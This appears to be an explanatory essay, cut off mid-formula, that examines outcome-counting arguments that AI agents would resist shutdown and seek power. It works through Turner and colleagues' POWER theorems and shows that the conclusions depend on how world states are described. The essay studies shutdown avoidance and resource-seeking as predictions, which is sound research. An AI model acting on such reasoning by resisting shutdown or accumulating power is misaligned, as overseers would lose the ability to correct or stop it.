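# Counting reachable outcomes: how arguments for convergent AI goals depend on how world states are told apart

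## What outcome-counting arguments claim

An outcome-counting argument is an argument that most goals favour a certain action because that action leaves more outcomes within reach. Writers on AI risk use such arguments to predict that a capable AI agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, would tend to resist shutdown and gather resources whatever its goal. An agent that has shut down for good has one possible future, while a running agent has many. If nobody knows the agent's goal, the outcome that best serves it is more likely to be among the running agent's many futures than to be the one left after shutdown.

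A convergence claim is a claim that agents with widely differing final goals would tend to pursue the same subgoal. Such claims predate the arguments that count outcomes. The best-known is the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom presents in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals, across very different goals and circumstances, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His first example is survival. An agent whose goal concerns the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. He argues in the same way that an agent has reason to prevent changes to its final goals. Bostrom credits the underlying idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, who wrote of "basic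 drives" in advanced AI systems.

Bostrom's sentence conflates two claims that Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The first is about what would help an agent reach its goals, and the second is about what agents will pursue. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he has other goals too. The counting arguments bear directly on the first claim, but they support the second only if we assume that agents act more or less optimally on a single overall ranking of outcomes.

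Bostrom states even the first claim loosely. He writes "almost any final goal" in one sentence and "a wide range" in the next, and offers no way to measure either. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, supplied a measure.

### States, actions and options

Their model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite list of states, a finite list of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action, not on how the agent got there. Most uses of the model add a reward function, which assigns a number to every state and so represents the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues leave it out, hold the world fixed, and ask how the best course of action changes across all possible reward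 functions.

Their running example has eight states. From the start, the agent can go left, go right, or enter shutdown, a terminal state where every action leads straight back to the same state. Going left or right leads into separate rooms, each with an entrance and two inner states, and neither room has a way back to the start. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay forever in either inner state, C or D, or move between them. In the left-hand room, whose inner states are A and B, the agent can stay in A, but from B it can only move to A.

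An option here is a whole future, not a single state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its visit distribution from a state s records how often an agent following it from s comes to each state, with a visit t steps ahead counted as γ^t. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count relative to earlier ones. Every policy has the same visit distribution from shutdown, with 1/(1 − γ) visits to shutdown and none to any other state. If γ is 0.9, that is ten visits. There are two visit distributions from A. At the same γ, the agent can stay, for ten visits to A, or alternate between A and B, for about 5.3 visits to A and 4.7 to B. There are three from C, since the agent can stay, alternate, or move to D and stay there. The set of all visit distributions available from s formally represents the agent's options at s.

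The value of a policy is the sum, over all states, of each state's reward multiplied by the visits to it. The optimal value is the largest such sum available. One of the three options at C, alternating between C and D, never affects the optimal value, because it averages the two states' rewards and an average cannot exceed the larger of them. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated, and several of their results can ignore them. Alternating between A and B can matter, because the agent cannot stay in B, so alternating is the best it can do if B's reward is the high one.

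### POWER and optimality probability

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure of it, which they write in capitals, is an average over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random from some chosen distribution, and V*(s, γ) is the optimal value from s under R, which is what an agent would collect if it made no mistakes. R(s) is the reward of the agent's current state. The agent collects this reward whatever it does next, so subtracting it leaves the part that the agent can influence. E averages over all the draws of R. The factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, turns the total into an average reward per step. It is the inverse of the total weight on later steps, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, which sums to γ/(1 − γ) and grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

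Now suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. From shutdown the agent collects the shutdown reward at every later step, so its average reward per step is a single draw, with mean 1/2. From C the agent does best to settle at whichever of C and D has the larger reward. Both draws fall below x with probability x², so the larger has density 2x and mean 2/3. Hence shutdown has a POWER of 1/2 and C a POWER of 2/3, at every discount rate. State A's POWER is between these, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because an agent with a high reward at B can collect it only every other step.

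If the agent can move immediately to any of n states and stay there, the expected maximum of n uniform draws is n/(n + 1), which is 3/4 for three states and 10/11 for ten. This calculation depends only on how many states there are and how they connect.

POWER is defined for states, so predicting behaviour requires a measure for actions. Turner and colleagues define an action's optimality probability as the probability, over the random draw of R, that some optimal policy takes it. When γ is 0, only the next state's reward matters. The rewards of the three next states come from the same distribution, so going left, going right and shutting down each have probability 1/3. As γ approaches 1, the optimal action depends on where the agent ends up, and integrating over uniform rewards gives about 0.47 for right, 0.29 for left and 0.24 for shutdown. In this small world, shutdown is still optimal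 for nearly a quarter of the draws, but its share shrinks as the number of resting places elsewhere grows.

The two measures usually agree, but not always. Turner's post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* gives an example in which college leads to either of two careers, while trade school leads to a third career or on to college. Trade school has more POWER because it keeps all three careers open, yet for most ways of rewarding the careers, the best plan is to go straight to college. An appendix to the 2021 paper contains a graph in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. So even perfect agents whose rewards are drawn uniformly don't always tend to head for the most powerful state they can reach. Their behavior depends on where they start and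 what lies on the way.

### What "most reward functions" means

All these numbers depend on the chosen distribution over reward functions. If the agent's reward function is certain to assign 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, then shutdown has the highest possible POWER, and the states in the two rooms have none, because the agent cannot reach shutdown from them. A sceptic could therefore dispute any result about uniform rewards by questioning the uniformity. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that would hold for any starting distribution, and they used permutations to get it.

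Take any reward function and reshuffle its numbers among the states. The set of all the reward functions that one can produce in this way is its orbit. Now compare two actions. For some members of the orbit the first action is strictly better, for some the second is, and for the rest neither is. "Most reward functions favour the first action" means that in every orbit the first group is at least as large as the second. (The formal definition covers probability distributions over reward functions, which one can reshuffle in the same way, and a single known reward function is a special case.)

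In the eight-state example, there are eight ways to put a reward of 1 on one state and 0 on the others. Going right is better than shutting down in three of them, where the 1 is on the right-hand entrance, on C or on D. Shutting down is better in one, and the two are equal in the other four. Going right and going left tie in this orbit, with three placements favoring each. The definition allows a tie because it requires only that the first group be no smaller than the second. There are 28 ways to put 1s on two states. Judged by long-run average reward, the right-hand room is better in 11 of them, the left-hand room is better in 9, and they are equal in 8.

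This sense of "most" is strong because it holds within every orbit, so there is no unusual starting distribution whose reshufflings are all exceptions. It is also weak, because a bare majority or even a tie is enough, and because every reshuffling gets the same weight. Turner and colleagues note that some members of an orbit may be likelier than others to end up in a real system, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The count covers the possible ways of assigning numbers to states, and connecting it with how engineers or training processes assign them takes a separate argument.

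### The copy condition

The theorems apply only when the options after one action contain a relabelled copy of the options after the other. The relabelling must swap some states in pairs and leave the rest unchanged. In the example, the relabelling that works swaps the two entrances, A with C, and B with D. It turns "stay in A" into "stay in C", and "alternate between A and B" into "alternate between C and D", both of which the right-hand room permits. The left-hand options do not contain a copy of the right-hand ones, because the right-hand room also permits staying in D and the left-hand room has no matching option.

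The proof uses this swap. If a reward function makes left strictly better than right, swapping its rewards makes right strictly better, because the right-hand room then offers everything the left-hand room did before, and the left-hand room offers only part of what the right-hand room did. Different reward functions have different swapped versions, so at least as many reward functions favor right as favor left. Turner and colleagues derive two results from this that hold at every discount rate. A state whose options contain a copy of another state's options has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. An action that leads to the larger set of options also tends to be optimal, provided that the agent cannot reach either region by some third route.

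Having a larger number of options is not enough for most reward assignments to favor a region. For example, an agent may be able to enter either a terminal state or a region with a hub and two spokes, where it must keep moving between the hub and one of the spokes and cannot stay in any state. In the long run, the region offers two options and the terminal state offers one. The rewards 10, 9, 7 and 0 can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. The terminal state has the better long-run average in 14 of them, and the region in 10. (If the starting state and a second 0 are included, the terminal state still wins, 32 to 28.) An agent in the region always averages the hub's reward with a spoke's, so it cannot settle at the best state. No relabelling of states turns "always here" into "half here, half there", so the region contains no copy of the terminal option and the theorem does not apply.

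Turner and colleagues acknowledge that exact copies are hard to find in an irregular world, and their result on shutdown uses a weaker version of the condition. If the agent maximises average reward over an unlimited future, only the long-run share of time in each state matters, not the order of early events. Copies are then easy to find. Shutdown offers one long-run possibility, staying there, and swapping shutdown with any other resting place matches it. So for most reward functions, an optimal agent does not end up in any given resting place, as long as there is at least one other. This implies only that a robot tends not to stay in a particular spot in the middle of a room; it may still pass through. But an agent cannot leave a terminal state, so tending not to stay in one means tending not to enter it. In the video game Pac-Man, where Turner and colleagues treat "game over" as a terminal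 state, moving into a ghost gives up thousands of other long-run possibilities. Most reward functions make it optimal to avoid immediate death, although hardly any of them resemble the game's own score.

Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. They conjecture, extrapolating from the theorems, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorems concern agents that act optimally in a finite world and see all of it. POWER credits an agent with anything that some policy would achieve. An appendix gives the example of a reader who has the power to win the lottery, because there is a policy on which the reader picks the winning ticket. Turner later added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post on this line of work, in which he called it "practically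 irrelevant to alignment", that is, to getting AI systems to pursue the intended goals.

Before any of these assumptions, the model's definition starts from a finite list of states, which every later step uses. A visit distribution has one entry for each state, and the reshufflings that define "most" move rewards among those entries. Shutdown counts as only one outcome because it is a single state with a single future. If it were listed as a million separate terminal states that merely look alike to us, the same theorems would favour shutting down, an objection that Turner takes up in *MDPs are not subjective*. The mathematics is equally valid for either list, so something outside it has to supply a state description, a rule for which physical situations count as the same state. The question is what fixes this rule, and whether anything fixes it firmly enough for the count to support a prediction.

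## How splitting or merging states changes the count

A small example shows that changing how states are described can change which choice leads to more outcomes. In answering this objection, Turner drew a graph with two ways out of a starting state. Going down leads straight to a terminal state. Going right leads to a fork, where one branch ends in a terminal state and the other leads to a second fork with two more. So going down can reach one terminal state, while going right can reach three.

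Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, and the agent hardly discounts the future. The rewards it collects on the way barely matter, so its best plan is to head for the terminal state with the highest reward. Each of the four terminal states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4, whatever the shape of the distribution.

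Now list the terminal state below as a million states that happen to look alike to us, and let the agent choose among them once it has gone down. There are now 1,000,003 terminal states, and still only three on the right. Going right is optimal with probability 3/1,000,003, or about one in 333,000. Both descriptions can fit the same world, if the million variants were there all along and the shorter list lumped them together. (The calculation gives every look-alike its own unrelated reward, which a real goal might not do.)

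### Reversing any comparison

The example generalises. Suppose one action leads to m terminal states and another to n, with m ≥ n ≥ 1. With independent rewards, the first action is optimal with probability m/(m + n), which is at least 1/2. Splitting one of the n states into m − n + 2 states gives the second action m + 1 states in total. The first action's probability then falls to m/(2m + 1), which is always below 1/2. In Turner's graph, m is 3 and n is 1, so four variants of the lower state are enough, and the probability that going right is optimal drops to 3/7.

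Splitting states on the other side raises the probability again, and by combining the two operations, someone who is free to choose the list can produce any fraction p/q strictly between 0 and 1. They can choose a whole number t large enough that pt is at least m and (q − p)t is at least n, then split states until the two sides have exactly pt and (q − p)t.

Splitting every terminal state into the same number of states doesn't change the probability that going right is optimal. If m terminal states are on the right and n are below, and each becomes k states, the probability is mk/(mk + nk) = m/(m + n), which is still 3/4 when m = 3 and n = 1. POWER is less stable. With uniform rewards on [0, 1], the best of the three states on the right is worth 3/4 on average and the state below is worth 1/2. If each state becomes a thousand, the averages become 3000/3001 and 1000/1001, so the gap in POWER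 shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.0007.

Merging can also reverse a comparison if n is at least 2. Merging all m states on the larger side into one lowers the first action's probability to 1/(n + 1). With five states against two, it falls from 5/7 to 1/3. If n is 1, merging within each side can at most produce a tie, since each side must keep at least one state.

Some states also cannot be merged in an MDP. In the eight-state world of Turner and colleagues, the agent can stay in D but not in B. If we merged the two, whether the agent could stay in the merged state would depend on which of them it was really in, and an MDP does not allow that. We can always merge terminal states with one another, because the agent stays in the merged state whatever it does. Splitting does not have this problem, because we can give each new state all the moves that the old one had.

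### When chance picks the variant

In these reversals, the agent picks among the new variants. If chance picks instead, with all million equally likely, going down is worth the average of a million independent rewards, which is almost exactly 1/2 for uniform rewards. Going right is better unless all three rewards there are below 1/2, so the probability that it is better is about 7/8. The split has raised this probability from 3/4, whereas in the reversals it lowered it.

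But the direction depends on the rewards. If each state has a reward of 1 with probability 1/100, and otherwise 0, the average reward below is about 0.01. Going right is then better only if at least one of the three states there has a reward of 1, which happens about 3% of the time.

Here, too, we can't say that "most reward functions" favor one action, because that would require every orbit to favor the same action. If one state has reward 1 and the rest have 0, going right wins in three placements of the 1 and going down wins in a million. If one state has reward 0 and the rest have 1, going right wins in a million placements of the 0 and going down wins in none. Turner and colleagues warn that irregular randomness in an environment can make their conditions hard to meet, and this is a simple example. Describing states more finely gives an agent more options only where it can control which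 of the finer states it reaches.

### The copy condition

The 2021 theorems rest on the copy condition, which concerns structure, but in Turner's graph splitting a state can reverse it just as it can reverse a bare count. Judged by long-run average reward, the options on the right contain a copy of the option below, since we can swap the lower terminal state with any of the three on the right. If we split the lower state into four or more, the three options on the right cannot contain a copy of the lower ones, but the lower ones do contain a copy of those three. The same theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going down.

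The running example in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* needs an even smaller change. In that example, the right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand one. Suppose the agent can stand at either end of A, and we list the two ends as separate states, A1 and A2. Wherever the agent could move to A before, it can now move to either end. If we swap the two entrances, C with A1, and D with A2, then every option in the right-hand room, whether staying in a state or moving between the two, has a match on the left. The left-hand room also has B, which gives it options with no match on the right. So the left now contains a copy of the right at every discount rate, and the theorem favours going left.

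The numbers follow. Before the split, the right-hand room won 11 to 9 when two states had a reward of 1 and the rest 0. With nine states there are 36 ways to place the two 1s, and the left-hand room wins 15 to 11, with 10 ties. For uniform rewards and almost no discounting, the probabilities change like this:

| Action | A as one state | A as two states |
|---|---|---|
| Go right | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Go left | 0.29 | 0.44 |
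| Shut down | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Shutdown loses ground here only because the split added a resting place somewhere else. Had the split fallen on shutdown, it would have gained.

The permutations behind these theorems only move rewards among the listed states, so they settle disputes about how likely each reward function is without changing the list. The theorems connect directly to the simple count when each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues note that permuting the rewards leaves the resulting distribution over reward functions unchanged, so its orbit has only one member and "most" becomes an ordinary inequality between two probabilities.

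### Counting and inclusion

Economists faced a similar choice when they tried to rank opportunity sets, or menus from which a person will later choose one item, by the freedom they offer. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms: (1) all menus with a single item offer equal freedom, (2) a menu of two items offers more freedom than either item alone, and (3) adding the same new item to two menus does not change their ranking.

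Together these axioms imply that menus must be ranked by how many items they contain. Any two one-item menus tie, so by the third axiom any two menus that differ in just one item also tie. We can turn any menu into any other of the same size by exchanging one item at a time, so all menus of equal size tie. We can then add the same items to both menus in the second axiom to show that any menu beats one with one fewer item. Pattanaik and Xu call this ranking "the naive principle of simply counting" the options.

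The axioms apply to whatever list of items we start with. A commuter who can take a train or a bus has two options, and a commuter who can also choose the colour of the bus has three or more. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of this literature, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) remark that several similar options may not offer as much freedom as the same number of distinct ones, and that making this precise requires a definition of dissimilarity. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a ranking based on similarity, and Lahiri (2001) gave three axioms for it in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*. Two of them refer to a similarity relation, which serves as a state description and has to be supplied.

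The survey also covers this problem in decisions where a person knows the possible outcomes of each action but has no probabilities for them. The number of circumstances that produce an outcome may reflect only an "arbitrary subdivision" of circumstances that nobody can tell apart. Barberà and colleagues point out that a person can still compare two sets of circumstances by checking whether one contains the other.

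Inclusion is where Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, starts. A person with a preference for flexibility rates every menu at least as highly as any smaller menu inside it. Kreps adds one more condition: if adding some items to a menu brings no gain, then adding them to a larger menu that contains it brings none either. He proves that a ranking of menus meets both conditions exactly when it fits a person who is unsure of their own future tastes and values each menu by

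value(menu) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s)

Here s ranges over possible future tastes, p(s) is the probability of s, and the maximum is the utility of the best menu item x under s. POWER has the same form, with reward functions in place of tastes and reachable options in place of the menu.

By Kreps's theorem, averaging over unknown goals is enough to favour a menu of outcomes only over its own subsets. If neither menu contains the other, as with the two actions in Turner's graph, some probabilities over goals favour one menu and some favour the other. To favour the action with more outcomes, we must also treat the listed states symmetrically, either by drawing their rewards independently from one distribution or by giving every reshuffling of the rewards equal weight. Splitting or merging states changes what that symmetry applies to.

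The economist James Foster's notion of *effective freedom* shows the same step. According to *Notes on Effective Freedom*, one menu offers at least as much as another if, under every preference ordering in some collection, it has an item at least as good as everything on the other. If the collection contains all possible strict orderings, this happens only when the first menu contains the second, because otherwise some ordering ranks a missing item first. Many pairs of menus then remain unranked. Barberà and colleagues explain that Foster ranks them all by counting, for each menu, the distinct items on all the menus it matches or beats. If the collection contains every ordering, that number is the size of the menu, which is Pattanaik and Xu's count. If it contains only one ordering, menus are ranked by their best items.

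Inclusion supports a weaker conclusion than a count but needs fewer assumptions. If every outcome reachable after one action is also reachable after another, and delay carries no penalty, the second action is at least as good for every reward function on those outcomes, so no distribution over reward functions is needed. When the best outcome is reachable either way, the two actions tie as optimal, and inclusion does not determine which one the agent will take.

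If every outcome open under one choice is also open under another, merging states keeps that true, even though it can change the count. Suppose a robot can stop now for good, or keep running and later settle in one of three states: off, in the library or in the lab. Stopping now leaves only "off", which is also open to the robot if it keeps running. If "off" and "in the library" are merged into "not in the lab", the running robot can still reach every outcome that the stopped one can. If all three states are merged, both choices leave the same single outcome, so the count goes from three against one to one against one. The inclusion survives because any merged outcome that contains an outcome open under both choices is also open under both.

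Splitting a state can mean that one action's outcomes are no longer a subset of another's. If "off" is a single state, the robot can reach it by stopping now or by running on and stopping later. If the outcome also records the day the robot stopped, stopping now leads to "off since Monday". A robot that keeps running can reach "off since Tuesday", the library and the lab, but not "off since Monday". A reward function that assigns 1 to "off since Monday" and 0 to every other state therefore makes stopping now strictly better. Neither set of outcomes contains the other, so the comparison again depends on counting, and further splits can change the count in favor of either action.

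Merging states can also create a new inclusion. If we merge the lower terminal state in Turner's graph with one of the three on the right, every outcome reachable by going down is also reachable by going right. So an inclusion found in a coarse description may disappear when we add detail, but one that holds in the finest description holds in every coarser one.

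## Distinct futures at fine physical resolution

The most detailed physical description of the world lists the position and motion of every particle. If each such list counts as a separate state, two different actions almost never lead to the same state, however similar the results look to us. For example, someone who flips a light switch and flips it back a second later has still warmed the air a little. In a model this detailed, nearly every sequence of actions leads to a different future, and most of the structure that outcome-counting arguments rely on disappears.

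### Why physical traces last

The complete state of an isolated system of particles determines its past as well as its future. Two different states therefore cannot evolve into the same state, because that state would then have two pasts. *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (2015) models a closed physical system as a finite set of states and a one-to-one map that takes each state to the next. It proves that the shortest exact description of the state does not get shorter over time, up to a constant, if the starting state and the law are independent of each other. A difference between two states can become impossible to detect in practice, but it doesn't disappear. If someone burns a letter, the exact motion of the smoke and the exact pattern of the heat still depend on what was written in it.

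Chaos, the exponential growth of small differences, then spreads the difference. *On the strong influence of molecular interactions over large distances* (2018) reports simulations of liquid water in which a small shift in the position of one molecule grew tenfold every 0.23 picoseconds (a picosecond is a trillionth of a second). It concludes that any particle in the universe affects the motion of any molecule within 33 picoseconds of the moment its influence arrives. Only the growth rate comes from the simulations. The conclusion is an extrapolation from that rate, at which 33 picoseconds allow about 143 tenfold increases, enough for even an extremely small initial shift to reach the size of a molecule.

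The French mathematician Émile Borel had made a similar point about gases in 1914. Moving one gram of matter by one centimetre, far outside the solar system, changes its gravity slightly, and that soon puts the molecules of a gas on Earth on completely different paths. In a rough calculation with the gram four light years away, the move changes the acceleration of an air molecule by about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁵ metres per second squared. In the 10⁻¹⁰ seconds between two collisions, that shifts the molecule by about 10⁻⁸⁵ metres. Because molecules are round, a small shift at the point of impact changes the angle at which they part, which produces a larger shift by the next impact. Each collision multiplies the shift by roughly the distance between collisions divided by the molecule's radius, which is 50 nanometres over 0.2, or 250. After 32 collisions the shift is larger than the molecule itself, and the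 molecule misses others it would have hit.

That estimate slightly overstates the effect of the pull, because a pull that every molecule feels equally changes no collisions. If only the difference in pull between two neighbouring molecules counts, the first shift is smaller by another factor of 10²⁴. The process then needs ten more collisions, but still takes about four nanoseconds in total. Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards* describes a similar result by the physicist Michael Berry, who calculated that uncertainty about a single electron makes a system of molecules unpredictable after 60 collisions.

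These calculations use classical physics, and they should not carry much weight on their own. A distance of 10⁻⁸⁵ metres has no known physical meaning. In quantum mechanics, two states of an isolated system stay exactly as distinguishable as they were at the start, so chaos can't turn two nearly identical quantum states into two clearly different ones. But the objection to outcome counting doesn't depend on such faint causes. Pressing a key moves an enormous number of atoms by a visible amount, so the state with the key pressed clearly differs from the state without it pressed from the beginning. Reversible laws keep the two states different, and chaos makes the difference very hard to undo by hand.

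Chaos also leaves many things unchanged. A small disturbance today may change the day a storm arrives a few months from now, but it won't bring snow to New York in July. The futures that follow two different actions are distinct, but most have the same temperature, prices and people.

### The unrolled tree

Ofer, a commenter on Turner's posts, turned this into an objection to POWER. Suppose a student records every action they take in a blog that nobody reads, and the state description includes the blog's content. Two students who reach the same job by different routes then end up in different states, because their blogs differ. Although the blog affects nothing else, no two sequences of actions now lead to the same state, so the graph becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point until the end.

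Besides a blog, Ofer's examples of action logs include a security camera in a robot's room, where the footage is part of the state, and a state that gives the location of every atom. His condition is that the full list of past actions can be inferred from every state the agent can reach, even if nobody could make the inference in practice.

Adding a log changes the probabilities in the eight-state example. At the start the agent can go left, go right or shut down. Turner and colleagues give their agents the same list of actions in every state, so there are three commands everywhere, even where they all have the same effect. In B, for instance, every command sends the agent to A. Suppose a log records every command for a fixed number of steps, even after shutdown. The three commands at B then lead to three different states, in which the room is the same but the log differs. Each of the three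 first moves now opens a branch of exactly the same shape, so under independent rewards each is optimal with probability 1/3 at every discount rate. Without the log, going right was clearly the most likely to be optimal.

The general result takes a short derivation. Let there be k actions in every state and a fixed number of steps, and let no two action sequences meet. Draw each state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution. Write V_h for the optimal value of a state with h steps left, including the state's own reward R. The last states are terminal, so the agent collects their reward forever:

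V_0 = R/(1 − γ)

V_h = R + γ × (the largest of the k values V_{h−1} at the next states)

All the last states have values drawn from the same distribution, and the draws are independent. One step earlier, each state's value comes from its own reward and the largest of k such draws, and no two states share a draw, because their branches never meet. So these values also all have the same distribution and are independent, and the same reasoning works back to the start. POWER leaves out the state's own reward and rescales, which gives

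POWER = (1 − γ) × E[the largest of k independent draws of V_{h−1}]

for any state with h steps left, where h is at least 1. Nothing in this expression depends on which state it is, only on how many steps remain. Whatever the agent does next, it arrives at a state with the same POWER. Each action is also optimal with probability 1/k, since the k branches have independent values from one distribution.

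States at different depths do differ. With uniform rewards on [0, 1] and almost no discounting, POWER comes to kʰ/(kʰ + 1). With two actions, that is 8/9 with three steps left, then 4/5, then 2/3, and 1/2 at the end. The agent loses POWER as time runs out, and it loses it at the same rate whatever it does. (In a tree that went on forever, every state would have the same POWER, but Turner and colleagues define their model only for finitely many states. Ofer's argument works with a finite tree.)

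The more careful notion of "most reward functions" also gives a tie. Swapping two whole branches turns every reward function that favours the first into one that favours the second, so every orbit contains equally many of each. Inclusion doesn't break the tie either, because the two branches share no states, so neither set of outcomes contains the other.

Turner accepts the calculation, but he and Ofer disagree about what it shows. It could mean that most goals in such a world really favour nothing in particular, or that POWER with independent rewards measures the wrong thing. The answer depends on what goals can be about.

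### Do reversible worlds always contain a log?

Ofer also claimed that any deterministic, time-reversible environment meets his condition, except where several actions cause the same change of state. That is too strong. Suppose an agent can move one place left or right around a ring of twelve positions, like the hours on a clock. Each move undoes the other, so going left and then right returns the agent to where it began, as does going right and then left. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 moves, but they lead to only six positions. Ofer's exception doesn't cover this case, since left and right never have the same effect from the same position. Someone who knows the final position and the last move can work out the previous position, but the final position alone isn't enough to work out the last move.

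No finite world, reversible or not, can keep a complete log of its history forever. For the state to reveal the whole history, every combination of a state and an action must lead to a different next state. With N states and k actions, where k is at least 2, there are kN combinations but only N possible next states, so some combinations must lead to the same state. A log of t steps from a single starting state needs at least kᵗ different states.

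A litre of ordinary air can be in roughly 10 to the power of 10²³ microscopic states, so with ten actions available per step it could in principle record the actions taken over about 10²³ steps. Two different action sequences are also unlikely to end in the same state by accident. If each sequence led to a microscopic state picked more or less at random, the chance that any two of 10²⁰ sequences ended in the same one would be about 10⁴⁰ divided by the number of states. The ring shows that this assumption of randomness can fail in an orderly world, but it is reasonable for real machines because they don't undo their own side effects. A real robot that rolls left and then right on a track has warmed the rail twice, stirred the air, and sent a little infrared light out of the window.

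A weaker claim still holds. If each action leaves some mark that later actions don't erase, such as heat or escaping light, the complete physical state contains the history of the agent's actions for longer than any agent is likely to run. Reversible laws are part of the reason, but they aren't enough unless the actions leave such marks.

Reversible laws do rule out one thing that the 2021 results use, a terminal state that the agent can enter from another state. If each action, taken alone, is one-to-one, it never takes two different states to the same next state. Every action takes a terminal state back to itself, so no action can also lead there from another state. An inescapable shutdown state that an agent can enter therefore exists only in a description that merges many physical states. At full resolution, a switched-off machine cools, gathers dust and rusts, and shutdown is a part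 of the tree where the agent's commands no longer make any difference.

More fundamentally, reversible physics is hard to combine with choice. The one-to-one law holds for isolated systems, and a system that takes commands from outside is not isolated. Including the agent's own hardware in the state makes the system isolated again, but a deterministic law then gives every state exactly one successor, because the hardware's present state determines which command it will send. POWER under uniform rewards is therefore 1/2 for every state, even those in which the agent was destroyed long ago, because no state offers more than one option.

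Ofer saw the problem and set it aside by supposing that the agent is a program outside the world, whose chosen text simply appears somewhere in it. The tree needs an assumption like this because it describes what would happen to a physical world under different interventions from outside, and physics doesn't imply that such a chooser exists.

### What still shows in the count

With the chooser outside, the number of possible futures still falls sharply if an agent's actions stop having any effect, but it need not fall if they affect only minor things. Suppose a prisoner in a cell and the ruler of a country each have 10 actions at every step and 20 steps to act. Each has up to 10²⁰ possible futures. The ruler's futures contain different laws, wars and cities, while the prisoner's contain different scratches on the wall and different movements of air, but at this resolution each distinct future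 counts once, whatever it contains. A third agent, whose commands stop having any effect after 5 steps, has at most 10⁵ futures, because its first five actions determine the rest.

Suppose one of the ten first actions leads to the agent being cut off after 5 steps, while the other nine let it act for all 20. Suppose also that rewards are independent and that only the state after the last step has a reward. The action that leads to being cut off can reach 10⁴ final states, and each of the others can reach 10¹⁹, so it has a probability of about one in 9 × 10¹⁵ of being optimal.

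The difference is much less clear in POWER. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of 10⁵ final states is worth about 0.99999 on average, and the best of 10²⁰ is worth almost exactly 1. An agent that knew which of its 10⁵ futures had the highest reward would therefore gain almost nothing, on average, from having 10²⁰ to choose from.

In the eight-state world, a finer description can even strengthen the case against shutdown. Suppose the log stops when the agent shuts down, just as a camera would have nothing more to film if somebody destroyed the robot. With 20 steps and three commands, left and right each lead to 3¹⁹ final states, while shutdown leads to one. The probability that shutdown is optimal is then about one in 2.3 billion, down from 0.24 in the original description. The two rooms were drawn differently so that left and right could be compared, but left and right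 are now equally likely to be optimal.

Turner argued to Ofer that this camera differs from Ofer's action logger because a dead robot can't influence what an ordinary camera records. The usual argument for avoiding death therefore still applies. A logger that kept recording commands from a destroyed robot would be supernatural. Ofer replied that the robot might instead be shut in a box where it could still move but affect nothing outside. For every purpose people care about, such a robot might as well be dead. Yet its movements inside the box still make a physical difference, so the tree goes on branching as before. Confinement doesn't lower the count at all at this resolution, because only a complete loss of influence does.

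Wealth can increase the number of futures indirectly if it buys the ruler more possible commands or more time to give them, but not if it is spent on a palace. If guards and doctors keep the ruler acting for one step longer than the prisoner, the ruler has ten times as many futures. If money buys more machines to command, the ruler may have 100 actions per step instead of 10, and 10⁴⁰ futures instead of 10²⁰. This second case needs a different model, because an MDP fixes the list of actions in advance.

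The figure of 10²⁰ overstates the prisoner's options, because he can't foresee which arrangement of air molecules will follow from which movement and so can't aim at any of them. If an agent knew nothing about where its movements led, every action would have about the same expected reward, and it would have no reason to prefer one movement to another, even if the actual rewards differed.

### Path entropy

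Physicists have a related measure of how many futures are open from a state. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, take all the paths that a system could follow from its present state x over a fixed time τ and define the causal path entropy as

S(x, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(path | x) ln Pr(path | x)

where the integral runs over all the paths and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which sets the units. When n paths are equally likely, this is k_B ln n. They then imagine a force that pushes the system towards states with higher path entropy. Its strength is a constant, which they call the causal path temperature, multiplied by the slope of S.

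In their simulations, this force moved a particle to the middle of a box. It also made a cart swing up a hanging pole and balance it. In a third simulation, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed another disc inside. In a fourth, two discs together pulled a string to bring an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that adaptive behaviour in general might come from agents maximising the diversity of the futures open to them, and that path entropy might provide a physical definition of wealth.

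If all action sequences in the unrolled tree are equally likely, the prisoner and the ruler have the same path entropy, 20 ln 10, or about 46 in units of k_B. The agent that is cut off after 5 steps has about 11.5.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, found much the same thing in the physics itself. He considers a system that moves in discrete time steps, where the next state is the present state plus a drift, which may depend on the state, plus random noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The entropy of a whole path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. In one dimension, a step with noise of variance ν has entropy

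½ ln(2πν) + ½

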